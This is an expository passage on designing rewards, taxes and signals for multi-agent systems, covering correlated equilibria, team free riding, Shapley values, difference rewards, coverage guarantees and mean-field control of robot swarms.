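To work out when taxes can remove bad equilibria, Hyland and colleagues use a deviation graph, whose nodes are joint policies. An arrow leads from one joint policy to another if a single agent can make the change alone, the change affects what happens, and the agent does not lose a goal that it was achieving. These are the changes that taxes could make worthwhile. Taxes can remove a finite set of bad joint policies exactly when there is a finite deviation graph with two properties:

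- Every bad joint policy has an arrow leading out of it.
- Every cycle involves at least two agents. (A cycle is a path that ends with the same events as it began with.)

Suppose that A is the only robot, that it can deliver its parcel by either road, and that the designer wants neither road to be an equilibrium. The graph then needs an arrow from north to south and another from south to north. To make both changes worthwhile, the designer would have to tax A less on the south road than on the north and also less on the north than on the south, which is impossible.

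With two robots, taxes can make all four combinations of definite choices unstable. The designer taxes A when the robots take different roads and B when they take the same one. If both robots are on the north road, B gains by moving south. A then gains by following, B by moving back north, and A by following again. These moves form a cycle, but neither robot has to rank any outcome above itself. If no agent's own arrows form a cycle, the designer can make every step worthwhile by lowering each agent's tax at each step along its arrows.

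The taxes in the example remove the bad equilibria but leave no equilibrium in definite choices. To guarantee an outcome, the designer must be able to remove every bad equilibrium and keep at least one good one. The graph test applies only to finite sets, but a game usually has infinitely many bad equilibria because Hyland and colleagues put no limit on how much agents' policies can remember. Limiting memory makes the set finite.

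Deciding whether taxes can support an outcome is 2EXPTIME-complete, even if the taxes are fixed. In the worst case, the running time of even the best algorithm grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. This is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. The agents' own goals alone make the problem this hard, since deciding whether such a game has any equilibrium is just as hard without costs. Deciding whether taxes can guarantee an outcome is at least as hard, and Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it is harder.

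All these methods also assume that the designer knows what the agents want. A later section covers agents with private information.

### Sharing a channel

Agents can reach some group outcomes without new rewards or taxes, as long as they have a way to link their choices. Suppose two agents share a radio channel. In each time slot exactly one of them should transmit, and each should get half the slots. As in the two-road game, both receive 1 if exactly one transmits and 0 otherwise.

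If each agent flips its own coin, they succeed in half the slots. No other probabilities do better if the agents must get equal shares. Suppose A transmits with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. Equal shares require *p*(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *p*), which means *p* = *q*, and two agents sharing one policy succeed in at most half the slots. Changing the rewards cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the agents choosing independently.

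If both agents watch the same coin, A can transmit on heads and B on tails. One of them then succeeds in every slot, and each gets half the slots on average. Neither gains by breaking the rule. On heads, A knows that B will stay silent, so A earns 1 by transmitting and 0 by staying silent. The agents can also take turns, with A using the odd-numbered slots and B the even-numbered ones. Their shares are then exactly equal after every second slot, but they have to keep count and agree on who starts.

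Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974). In a retrospective on that paper, Forges and Ray (2024) explain that it defines a correlated equilibrium implicitly, as a Nash equilibrium of the game with added signals that players receive before they act.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an explicit definition. Chance picks a combination of actions from a known distribution, and each player learns only its own part, as a suggestion. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by responding to its suggestions in some other way while the others follow theirs. For two players, let *P*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that chance suggests *j* to the first and *k* to the second, and let *u* be the first player's payoff. Then for every suggestion *j*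 and every alternative *j*′,

Σₖ *P*(*j*, *k*) [*u*(*j*, *k*) − *u*(*j*′, *k*)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for the second player. On the channel, *P* is ½ for "A transmits, B is silent" and ½ for the reverse.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, and so is the requirement that each agent transmit half the time. A designer can therefore use linear programming to look for one with a given group property.

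Private suggestions can achieve more than a coin that everyone sees, as an example from Aumann's 1987 paper shows. In terms of the channel, suppose each agent can send either light or heavy traffic, with these payoffs for A and B:

| | B light | B heavy |
|---|---|---|
| A light | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A heavy | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The three Nash equilibria give payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔). Suppose a random draw picks, with equal probability, one of the three combinations in which the agents don't both send heavy traffic, and each agent sees only its own suggestion. If A's suggestion is "heavy", A knows that B's is "light", so A gets 7 by following and 6 by switching. If A's suggestion is "light", B is equally likely to send light or heavy traffic, so A expects 4 from following and 3½ from switching. Both agents do best to follow, and each averages 5, for a total of 10, which is higher than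 in any Nash equilibrium. The suggestions must stay private because if both agents knew that the draw had picked light traffic for both, each would switch to heavy and expect 7 instead of 6.

Signals do not help when they suggest an action that is against an agent's interest whatever the others do. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and its partner gets 0. If a coin decided who defects, each player would average 3. But the player told to cooperate would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too, so the designer has to change the payoffs. Correlation also does not raise payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, as Forges and Ray note.

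On the channel, the shared coin supports the fair split but does not guarantee it, because the agents are also in equilibrium if both ignore the shared coin and flip their own. Banerjee, Chen and Sun construct rules that make the wanted outcome the only correlated equilibrium. One reason to require this is Aumann's 1987 theorem, which shows that if players start from the same beliefs about the world and each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium, even if no designer has arranged any signals.

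Forges and Ray review laboratory experiments in which a mediator made recommendations to subjects. The vast majority followed them, though their reasons for doing so are hard to tell apart.

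## Dividing a team's reward among its members

In the previous section, a designer with its own budget imposed fines and paid bonuses. Business partners usually have only the value of their joint work to divide, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows what they lose under that restriction. It studies free riding, in which team members work less than would be best for everyone because they share the benefit of their work with the others and nobody can observe how much each person did.

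Suppose two agents, A and B, exert efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂ and together produce *e*₁ + *e*₂. An effort of *e* costs an agent *e*²/2, and the surplus is the output minus both costs. Raising an effort slightly adds 1 per unit to the output and *e* per unit to the cost, so the surplus is highest when both efforts are 1. The output is then 2, the costs total 1, and the surplus is 1.

If the agents split the output equally, A ends up with (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 − *e*₁²/2. A receives only half of what its extra effort adds, so it chooses an effort of ½, and so does B. Together they produce 1 at a cost of ⅛ each, for a surplus of 0.75. Unequal fractions give a smaller surplus. For example, if A keeps everything, A chooses an effort of 1, B does nothing, and the surplus falls to 0.5.

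Fixed fractions are the simplest way to share, but a rule could also pay bonuses at some levels of output or impose fines at others, as long as the payments always add up to the output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that no such rule makes the best efforts an equilibrium. Suppose both agents work at 1, and A considers cutting its effort to 0.9. This would save A 0.095 and lower the output from 2 to 1.9. To deter A, the rule has to pay A at least 0.095 less when the output is 1.9. But B could have caused the same drop, and payments depend only on the output, so B must also get at least 0.095 less. The total paid then falls by at least 0.19 while the output falls by only 0.1, so the payments no longer add up to the output.

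The problem disappears if the team can discard some of its money. In one of Border's examples, each agent gets a fixed bonus if the output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. With bonuses of 0.9, each agent gains by putting in an effort of 1, at a cost of 0.5, as long as the other does too. But if one agent does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn the bonus. Both agents doing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium, so the bonuses don't guarantee the best outcome.

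Notes on a later Holmstrom paper, titled *Holmstrom (1999)*, give a rule that does guarantee it here. Each agent gets half the output if the output is at least 2, and the output minus 1 if it is lower. Below 2, each agent gains the full value of any extra effort, so the only equilibrium is for both to work at 1. The payments then add up to exactly the output. If the output were 1.9, each agent would get 0.9, and the team would have to destroy the remaining 0.1. According to the notes, the agents would renegotiate at that point because both would rather share what is left, and if they expect to do so, they have no reason to work harder. Holmstrom's solution is a principal, an outsider who runs a scheme that does not balance the budget. He suggests that this gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships.

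The theorem also assumes that agents value every unit of money equally and that effort is hidden. If agents instead dislike risk, the team could use a lottery that picks one agent to pay a large fine to the other whenever output falls short (Rasmusen 1987, replying to Holmstrom). The budget would still balance, and the risk of being fined would deter shirking. If the designer could measure effort, A could receive *e*₁ and B could receive *e*₂, which would balance the budget and make 1 the best effort for both.

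### When everyone can see who did what

Making the agents' choices visible does not always help. Suppose that delivery robots each choose a district to serve. A reward is local if it depends only on a robot's own district and on which other robots are there, and scalable if the same rule applies however many robots and districts there are. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) proved that if rewards are local, scalable and budget-balanced, a designer must compute Shapley values to guarantee an equilibrium in which no robot randomizes its choice. Even then, the designer cannot guarantee that the best joint choice is an equilibrium.

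Budget-balanced rules under which the robots never settle are easy to find. Suppose there are two districts, each worth 10 whether one robot serves it or two. A robot alone in a district gets 10. When both are in the same district, A gets 20 and B gets −10. A therefore gains by joining B whenever they are apart, and B then gains by moving to the other district.

The Shapley value is a way of dividing a group's output that avoids such chases. It pays each agent its average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. If A alone would earn 6 in a district, B alone would earn 2, and the two together earn 10, then A contributes 6 when it arrives first and 8 when it arrives second. Its Shapley value is 7. B contributes 2 or 4, so its value is 3, and the two add up to 10. For a group of *n* agents in which every subgroup *S* would earn *W*(*S*), agent *i* gets

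Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*W*(*S* with *i*) − *W*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all subgroups *S* that leave *i* out and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*.

The robots settle under this rule because every district, with any number of robots, can be given a score that falls by a robot's Shapley value when that robot leaves. In this case, the district's score is 0 when it is empty, 6 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 9 with both. If A leaves and B stays, the score drops from 9 to 2, and the difference of 7 is A's Shapley value. If B leaves and A stays, it drops by 3, B's Shapley value. A robot that moves to earn more therefore raises the total of all the districts' scores. Because there are finitely many ways to assign robots to districts, these moves must end, and the result is an equilibrium.

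In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman prove the converse for a slightly wider family, the generalised weighted Shapley values, which can favour some agents over others. They show that any budget-balanced rule outside this family leaves some game without an equilibrium in definite choices. The practical difficulty is the number of subgroups, which is over a million for 20 robots. Marden and Roughgarden note in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* that Shapley values frequently lead to equilibria close to the best possible outcome.

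An example with two robots shows why no budget-balanced rule can always make the best joint choice an equilibrium. Suppose the harbour is worth 10 and the hill 4, and a second robot in the same district adds nothing. One robot can serve only the harbour, while the other can serve either district. The best total is 14, with one robot in each district.

If both robots serve the harbour, their rewards add up to 10, so at least one of them gets 5 or more. If that robot is the one with a choice, it gets at least 5 by sharing the harbour but only 4 on the hill, so it leaves the hill and the total falls to 10. The designer could prevent this case by giving that robot nothing when it shares the harbour. But then the other robot would get all 10, and the same problem would arise wherever the other robot was the one with a choice, because a local rule cannot take account of which robot had an alternative.

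Marden and Wierman avoid both limits by adding a state, extra information on which the rewards can depend. They had already proposed this in an earlier version of the work, *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009). For the two robots, the state could record which robot reached each district first, and that robot could keep the district's whole value. If the robot without a choice is already at the harbour, the other gets 0 for joining it and 4 for serving the hill, so the best joint choice is an equilibrium and the budget still balances. This simple state does not guarantee the best outcome, because if the robot with a choice reaches the harbour first, it keeps 10 and has no reason to leave.

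More elaborate states can do better. In *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, Li and Marden (2013) give a systematic method for designing local objectives with added states, and prove that the equilibria of the resulting game are exactly the joint choices that optimise the group's objective.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Engineers can often drop budget balance because a robot's reward is just a number in its software, which nobody has to fund. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) argue that the constraint makes sense when people share real costs but matters little for agents whose objectives a designer writes.

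Without it, the designer can use difference rewards. If *G* is the group's score, agent *i*'s difference reward is

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all agents' choices) − *G*(the same choices without agent *i*).

The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so if *i* changes its choice while the others keep theirs, *D*ᵢ and *G* change by the same amount. Any change by one agent that raises its own reward therefore raises the group's score, and the best joint choice is always an equilibrium. At the harbour, a second robot adds nothing and gets 0, so the robot with a choice gets more by going to the hill, where it earns 4.

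Difference rewards can add up to more or less than the group produces. In the district where A and B earn 10 together, A gets 10 − 2 = 8 and B gets 10 − 6 = 4, for a total of 12. When both robots serve the harbour, each gets 0.

Shapley values are difference rewards for a score that differs from the team's output. In the district with scores of 0, 6, 2 and 9, A's Shapley value is what A adds to the score. Gopalakrishnan (2013), in *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*, proves that this connection is general, and that a local rule needs this form to guarantee an equilibrium even if the budget does not have to balance. The connection also explains what went wrong at the harbour. With Shapley values, the harbour scores 10 with one robot and 15 with two. Robots that each improve their own reward also raise the score, so they move towards 15 with both at the harbour, although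 splitting up scores only 14 and is worth more to the designer.

Agents that pursue their own rewards can hurt the group even when those rewards add up to the group's score. Any change that makes every agent better off must then help the group, but an agent can also gain at the others' expense. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the example of rush-hour traffic. Even if the group's score is the sum of how well each driver does, drivers who each look after themselves still end up in a jam, because each one changes only its own route and can benefit while slowing the others down.

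Calculating an agent's difference reward requires working out what the score would have been without that agent. Over many steps, one agent's action can influence what others do later, so the designer has to remove everything the agent affected. In the simulated kitchen from an earlier section, a difference reward would have credited both cooks, because there would have been no meal without the one who supplied the ingredients.

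### Seven nights at a bar

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer compared equal division, a team reward and a difference reward in the 168-agent version of Brian Arthur's bar problem mentioned earlier. Each week, every agent chose one of seven nights. A night with *x* visitors added *x* × exp(−*x*/6) to the group's score. This peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and is close to zero when the bar is packed.

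Putting six agents on each of the seven nights would place only 42 of the 168 agents. The best arrangement therefore puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, for a score of about 13.2.

The agents learned in a simple way. Each kept an estimate of the reward for every night, adjusted the estimate for the night it had just attended, and picked nights with higher estimates more often. In a typical run, the scores in week 2,000 were as follows:

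| Reward | Group's score |
|---|---|
| Equal division of each night's score among its visitors | 3.25 |
| Team reward | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

Equal division failed because a visitor's share, exp(−*x*/6), falls with every extra visitor. The agents all look for the quietest night, so they spread out evenly at about 24 a night, which makes every night too crowded. With difference rewards, an even spread is unstable. An agent that is one of 24 visitors lowers that night's score by 0.058, but it would lower another night's score by only 0.052 if it became the 25th visitor there, so it gains by moving. As more agents move to the crowded night, each new arrival lowers that night's score by less, and the other nights improve.

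The team reward also led to the best arrangement eventually, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night counted towards the score, it took 1,250 weeks, or five times as long. Subtracting the score without the agent removes much of the noise that the other 167 agents add to a team reward. Wolpert and colleagues found that the team reward worked well in small groups and worse as they grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected by size. It also requires less communication, because an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night. (Language-model agents face other versions of the problem in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) and *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026).)

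The best score still leaves 132 of the 168 agents in a packed bar. Difference rewards train agents to raise whatever score the designer chooses, and this score does not count how many agents have a good evening.

### Improving the worst equilibrium at the expense of the best

Difference rewards make the best joint choice an equilibrium, but they do not rule out worse equilibria. Suppose the harbour is still worth 10 but the hill is now worth 9. Robot A can serve either, while robot B can serve the harbour or stay idle. If A serves the harbour and B stays idle, the score is 10. A's reward would fall from 10 to 9 if it moved to the hill, and B would add nothing by joining A at the harbour, so neither has a reason to change. The score would be 19 if A served the hill and B served the harbour. Neither robot would have a reason to change under a team reward either.

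Under a rule that Gairing proposed in 2009, the robots no longer get stuck. A robot alone in a district gets the district's full value, two robots in the same district each get about 0.418 of it, and three each get about 0.254. B now gets 4.18 by joining A at the harbour, which cuts A's reward to 4.18 too. A therefore moves to the hill for 9, and the robots reach the best score.

But the same rule leads to a worse result in the earlier example, where the hill was worth 4 and one robot could serve only the harbour. The other robot would now get 4.18 at the harbour but only 4 on the hill, so it moves to the harbour. The score falls from 14 to 10, and the best joint choice is no longer an equilibrium.

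Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. In a coverage problem, agents choose resources, and the group's score is the total value of the resources chosen by at least one agent. The paper considers local rules under which an agent's reward never rises when others choose the same resource. The designer must fix the rule without knowing the resources, their values or each agent's options, so the guarantees below are fractions of the best possible score in the least favourable case, with no limit on how many agents can choose the same resource. The price of anarchy is this fraction for the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the fraction for the best equilibrium.

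| Rule | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| An intermediate rule | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Gairing's rule | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The last figure is 1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is now Euler's number, about 2.718. No local rule of this kind can guarantee a larger share of the best score in its worst equilibrium, and any rule that achieves this share can guarantee no more in its best equilibrium. A rule that always makes the best joint choice an equilibrium can guarantee at most half the best score in its worst equilibrium. If every agent receives the team reward, the worst equilibrium can also score only half as much as the best joint choice.

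Which guarantee matters more depends on how the agents learn. Some learning rules lead a group to its best equilibrium, and a designer who can use one of these has good reason to choose difference rewards. If the agents may stop at any equilibrium, Gairing's rule gives a better guarantee. Unless P = NP, this guarantee also matches the best that any fast central algorithm can offer for the standard version of the problem, in which all agents have the same options.

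The figure of 0.632 improves when agents who choose the same resource duplicate less of one another's work. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) constructs rewards for problems in which each extra agent at a resource adds no more than the one before. These rewards guarantee 1 − *c*/*e* of the best score in every equilibrium. The curvature *c* is the fraction by which the last agent's contribution falls below the first agent's, so it is 0 when they contribute equally and 1 when the last agent adds nothing. If two drones each have an even chance of finding a target, the first adds ½ to the chance of success and the second adds ¼, so the curvature is ½ and the guarantee is about 0.816. For the same kind of search, difference rewards guarantee only 0.5 across all cases.

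The trade-off in coverage problems comes from keeping the rewards local. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that a little more information lets a rule guarantee 0.632 in the worst equilibrium and 1 in the best. Under this rule, each agent compares the most valuable unchosen resource it could choose with the most valuable unchosen resource that it or any agent in a certain group could choose. The group consists of the agents whose current places it could take, the agents whose places those agents could take, and so on. If the first resource is at least as valuable as the second, the agent gets the difference reward. Otherwise it gets the reward under Gairing's rule.

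This solves both of the robots' problems. When B is idle and A could be serving a hill worth 9, none of B's own options is as valuable, so Gairing's rule applies and B gets 4.18 for pushing A out of the harbour. When the hill is worth 4 and the robots are already in different districts, no better resource is left unserved. The robot on the hill then gets the difference reward, which would be 0 at the harbour, so it stays there on the hill.

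## Robot swarms that must spread out in set proportions

In the coverage problems above, one robot per district was enough, but some tasks need a particular number of robots at each site. Suppose 100 identical robots monitor two flooded sites, and the designer wants 70 at site A and 30 at site B, no matter which robots go where.

The simplest reward is a fixed amount for each site. As on the two roads, all 100 robots then go to whichever site has the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, 70:30 is an equilibrium, but so is every other split.

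A reward that falls as a site fills up works better. Let *x* be the share of the swarm at A and *y* the share at B. Each robot at A gets 0.7 − *x*, and each robot at B gets 0.3 − *y*. In a swarm of 100 split 70:30, every robot gets 0. A robot that moved from A to B would raise B's share to 0.31 and get −0.01. Moving from B to A would also give −0.01, so no robot gains by moving. At 71:29, a robot at A gets −0.01 and could get 0 by moving to B. If every robot picks a site without randomizing, 70:30 is the only equilibrium split.

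The robots still have to settle which of them go to A. If they choose at the same moment without communicating, they can share a random policy in which each goes to A with probability 0.7. With 100 robots, the number at A then averages 70, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 robots, and exactly 70 go there only about 9% of the time. For *N* robots, the standard deviation of the proportion at A is √(0.21/*N*), so it falls from 4.6 percentage points with 100 robots to 0.46 with 10,000.

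A designer could program this policy directly for a single choice between two sites. Rewards matter when the robots must make many moves and nobody knows in advance which ones will produce the right proportions.

### Replacing the robots with a distribution

One hundred robots can choose between two sites in about 10³⁰ ways, but these produce only 101 different headcounts. Mean-field models use this simplification by tracking the population distribution, the share of agents in each state or taking each action, and they treat the population as infinitely large. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) describes this as replacing the population with one representative agent and a distribution. The agents must be interchangeable, and no single agent can be able to change the distribution. If each robot in an infinite swarm independently chooses site A with probability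 0.7, exactly 70% of the robots go there.

The designer can now score the distribution itself. A suitable group objective for the two sites is

*F* = −½(*x* − 0.7)² − ½(*y* − 0.3)²,

which is 0 at 70:30 and negative everywhere else. No pair of fixed rewards adds up to such a score, because their total is a straight line in *x*.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Task-Driven Robotic Swarm Control via Collision Avoidance and Learning Mean-Field Control*, let the objective be any function of the robots' positions. They prove that the best policy for an infinite swarm is nearly optimal for a large finite one, as long as the function is continuous, so that a small change in the distribution changes the score only slightly. (A hard limit on how many robots may be in one place is not continuous, and a later section covers such limits.)

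### One planner or many separate robots

In mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy for the whole swarm to maximise the group's objective. In a mean-field game, each robot chooses the policy that is best for itself, taking the swarm's distribution as given. In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Guo and Laurière (2026) define an equilibrium of such a game as a policy and a distribution, where the policy is a best response to the distribution and the distribution is the one that results when every robot uses that policy.

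These approaches can give different answers even with the same rewards. Suppose a planner maximises the average of the rewards above, which is

*x*(0.7 − *x*) + *y*(0.3 − *y*).

The average is highest at 60:40, where it is 0.02, compared with 0 at 70:30. At 60:40, robots at A get 0.1 and robots at B get −0.1, so robots at B, left to themselves, would move to A until the split reached 70:30.

The planner stops at 60:40 because it counts the effect of each move on the other robots. A robot that moved from B to A would gain 0.2, and it counts only that gain. The robots already at A would lose 0.6 in total from the extra crowding, and those left at B would gain 0.4 from the extra room, so the group would gain nothing.

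The same formula therefore produces the right split when each robot maximises its own reward, but the wrong one when a designer trains the swarm to maximise its average reward.

### Paying each robot for its marginal effect

The rewards 0.7 − *x* and 0.3 − *y* are the derivatives of *F* with respect to *x* and *y*. If a small share ε of the swarm moves from B to A, *F* changes by about ε times the reward at A minus the reward at B. A robot therefore gains by moving exactly when a small movement in the same direction would raise the group's score. These rewards are the difference reward for a swarm so large that one robot's contribution becomes a derivative.

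As with other difference rewards, the planner's best distribution is therefore always an equilibrium.

The converse needs *F* to be concave, which means that its graph never rises above any of its tangents. Let *m*(*s*) be the share of robots at site *s* in some equilibrium, *r*(*s*) the reward there, and *m*′ any other distribution. Every robot is already at a site that pays the most, so moving to *m*′ at the current rewards cannot raise the average reward:

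Σ *r*(*s*)[*m*′(*s*) − *m*(*s*)] ≤ 0.

The left side is also the change in *F* along its tangent. A concave function stays on or below its tangent, so *F*(*m*′) cannot exceed *F*(*m*), and the equilibrium is one of the planner's best distributions.

In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) proved the equivalence for tasks with many steps, replacing the shares at each site with occupancy measures. Their setting includes exploration, where the objective is entropy, a measure of how evenly visits are spread across places. The derivative of this objective gives a robot more reward for being in places that few others visit. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) states the main assumption, that a change in one agent's policy leaves the distribution unchanged.

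If *F* is strictly concave, with no flat stretches, only one distribution is best, and the rewards guarantee that distribution. *Reimagining Demand-Side Management with Mean Field Learning* (2023) uses the same argument for a group cost, which must be strictly convex instead.

Guo and Laurière give a test for uniqueness, known as Lasry–Lions monotonicity, that does not require a group objective. The test takes any two different distributions, multiplies the difference in reward at each site by the difference in share, and adds up the results. If the sum is negative for every such pair, and crowding does not affect how agents move, then all equilibria have the same distribution. For the two sites the sum is −(*x* − *x*′)² − (*y* − *y*′)², which is negative whenever the splits differ. Individual robots can still behave differently from one equilibrium to another, since 70% of the robots could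 always go to A, or every robot could go there 70% of the time.

Guo and Laurière prove that if a finite group of agents all use an equilibrium policy from the game with infinitely many agents, the most that any one of them can gain by switching policies shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The theorem requires that rewards be continuous and that agents' movements not depend on the population, and it considers only policies based on the time and the agent's own state. In the example, if each of the 100 robots goes to A with probability 0.7, one robot could raise its expected reward by 0.0012 by always going to A.

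### Objectives that are not concave

Suppose the designer wants the robots to gather at one site, preferably A, and scores them by *x*² + ½*y*², where *x* and *y* are the fractions of robots at A and B. The highest score is 1, with everyone at A. The marginal rewards are 2*x* at A and *y* at B. If everyone is at B, each robot gets 1 and would get almost nothing by moving to A alone, so the swarm stays at B with a score of ½. In a third equilibrium, one-third of the robots are at A. The reward is then ⅔ at both sites, and the score is ⅓, the lowest possible.

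A planner that chooses the policy for all the robots can avoid this trap by sending them all to A, but separate robots cannot, because each learns from its rewards only about small movements. Guo and Laurière describe a similar game in which animals are safest near their group. The animals can gather in any of several equally good places, each of which gives a different equilibrium.

A designer can at least look for such equilibria before deploying the swarm. Guo and Laurière turn the search into minimising a function that is zero only at an equilibrium. Optimisation algorithms can then find several equilibria, sometimes all of them, but they may also get stuck where the function is above zero.

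Marginal rewards also become harder to calculate when crowding affects how agents move. In an epidemic model in the same monograph, a person's risk of infection rises with the share already infected, so one person's decision to socialise affects others' future health as well as the current distribution. A reward equal to the derivative of today's group score would leave out that later harm.

### When nobody can see the distribution

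If the designer's sensors cannot measure the share of robots at each site, each robot's reward can depend only on its own site, so the designer must again use a fixed reward for each site.

If the reward can depend on the shares but the robots cannot see them, the robots can still use the 0.7 policy. However, they cannot correct a bad draw. Suppose 76 robots end up at A. If they knew the count, each could move to B with probability 6/76. The split would then average 70:30, with an error of about 2.4 points instead of 4.6. If a robot could see only ten others, chosen at random, its estimate of the share at A would have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

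Letting the robots see the distribution can also make things worse. At 76:24, B gives a higher reward, so if all 100 robots switch to their best response at once, they all go to B, and next time they all go to A. Learning methods avoid this by changing policies gradually or by responding to an average of past distributions. Guo and Laurière note that some of these methods provably converge in special cases where the rewards are derivatives of a group objective.

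### Training a planner on 300 robots

Cui and colleagues tested mean-field control because it can be hard to design individual rewards that produce a desired group behaviour. Their simulated robots moved around a square 4 units wide, by at most 0.2 units per step. The square was divided into 36 cells, and the planner's input was the share of robots in each. Its output was an average movement and a spread for each cell, from which each robot there drew its own movement at random. They trained the planner on 300 robots with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

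One of the three tasks closely resembles the 70:30 problem. The robots had to form two equal clusters around points 2 units apart, and the score depended on how far they would have to travel, on average, to match the target distribution. The other two tasks were to gather at one point and to attend to jobs that appeared at random places.

For comparison, the researchers used the same algorithm and a similar neural network to train robots as separate learners with shared parameters. Each learner saw the same map and its own position. The separate learners did well at gathering when there were few robots, but training failed when there were many. They became unstable on the cluster task and failed completely on the random jobs. The planner learned steadily on all three, and in a sample run with 100 robots, the two clusters had formed by step 50. Cui and colleagues repeated each training run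 only three times, and they acknowledge that other training settings might have helped the separate learners.

The planner does not always have to stay in contact with the swarm. Without random jobs, an infinite swarm follows a predictable course, so the researchers could calculate all the instructions in advance and let each robot follow them using only its own position. This made little difference to gathering. On the cluster task, small swarms lost some accuracy because the robots could not correct for uneven starting positions, but the loss shrank as the swarm grew.

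Real robots also take up space, which the infinite-swarm model leaves out. Cui and colleagues added a rule that pushes robots apart when they come close. Strong repulsion worsened the results in large swarms, while weaker repulsion kept the results close to the infinite-swarm prediction. Ten small quadcopters used precalculated instructions and this rule to follow a moving target distribution without colliding.

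### Learning without a centre

Cui and colleagues still trained the policy centrally. Benjamin and Abate (2025) removed the central trainer in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*. They simulated 500 agents on a grid, each with its own neural network, learning from a single run without resets. Agents could communicate only with others within a certain distance. They exchanged observations to estimate the population distribution, and rewards to estimate the group average they were trained to increase.

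As in the bar problem, an agent can learn little about its own actions from a reward shared by everyone, so Benjamin and Abate added a step. After each update, every agent tries its new policy for a while and adds up its rewards. It then broadcasts the policy with this total, and agents tend to copy the policies with the highest totals.

The researchers tested six tasks: two in which agents had to gather, and four in which they had to spread out, for example over several targets or around a ring. With a single round of communication per update, the networked agents clearly outperformed agents that learned alone on all six tasks. They also outperformed a central learner on all four spreading tasks, whatever the communication range. On the gathering tasks, agents with shorter ranges did worse than the central learner. The central learner was a fairly weak baseline because it gave every agent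 the policy that one arbitrary agent had learned, whether or not that policy was good.

Copying has a drawback when agents need to behave differently. On the spreading tasks, shorter ranges generally worked better, most clearly when the agents had to cover several targets. With a shorter range, a good policy spread to some of the agents but not all.

These agents try to raise the average reward, so with the rewards 0.7 − *x* and 0.3 − *y* they would aim for a 60:40 split instead of 70:30. Giving every agent the group score *F* would correct the target, but all agents would then report the same total and have no basis for choosing whom to copy. The designer needs individual rewards that differ between agents and still average to the group's score.

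Adding robots reduces some errors but not others. Benjamin and Abate cite earlier proofs that the error from using the infinite-swarm solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, as the 4.6-point error in the example does. But Carmona and Laurière emphasise that a shared source of randomness can keep agents correlated even in an infinite population. For example, a gust of wind might blow a tenth of the drones from A to B, whether the swarm has 100 drones or 10,000. Instructions calculated in advance cannot correct for this, so either the planner or the drones must observe what happened. Carmona, Laurière and Tan (2019), in *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, handle such shocks by letting the planner's choice depend on the current distribution.

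### Inferring the reward from the swarm

Sometimes a designer can demonstrate a behaviour but cannot write down a reward for it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues applied this to swarms of identical agents that each see only their surroundings in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016). They looked for a single reward, based on what one agent can see, that would make the whole swarm behave like the example.

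The method starts with a guess at the reward and trains the swarm on it. It then changes the reward so that the example outscores every policy learned so far by as wide a margin as possible, trains the swarm again, and repeats the process. Because the agents are interchangeable, they all have the same expected return, so the method can use techniques designed for a single agent.

In the first test, 200 simulated particles moved at constant speed, each turning towards the average direction of its neighbours. The learning agents observed only the angle between their own direction and that average. The method inferred a high reward for small angles, and agents trained on it lined up almost as well as the original particles and much better than agents trained on a handmade function that rewarded only near-perfect alignment. In the second test, 10,000 cells on a grid copied the majority of their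 24 nearest neighbours, with similar results.

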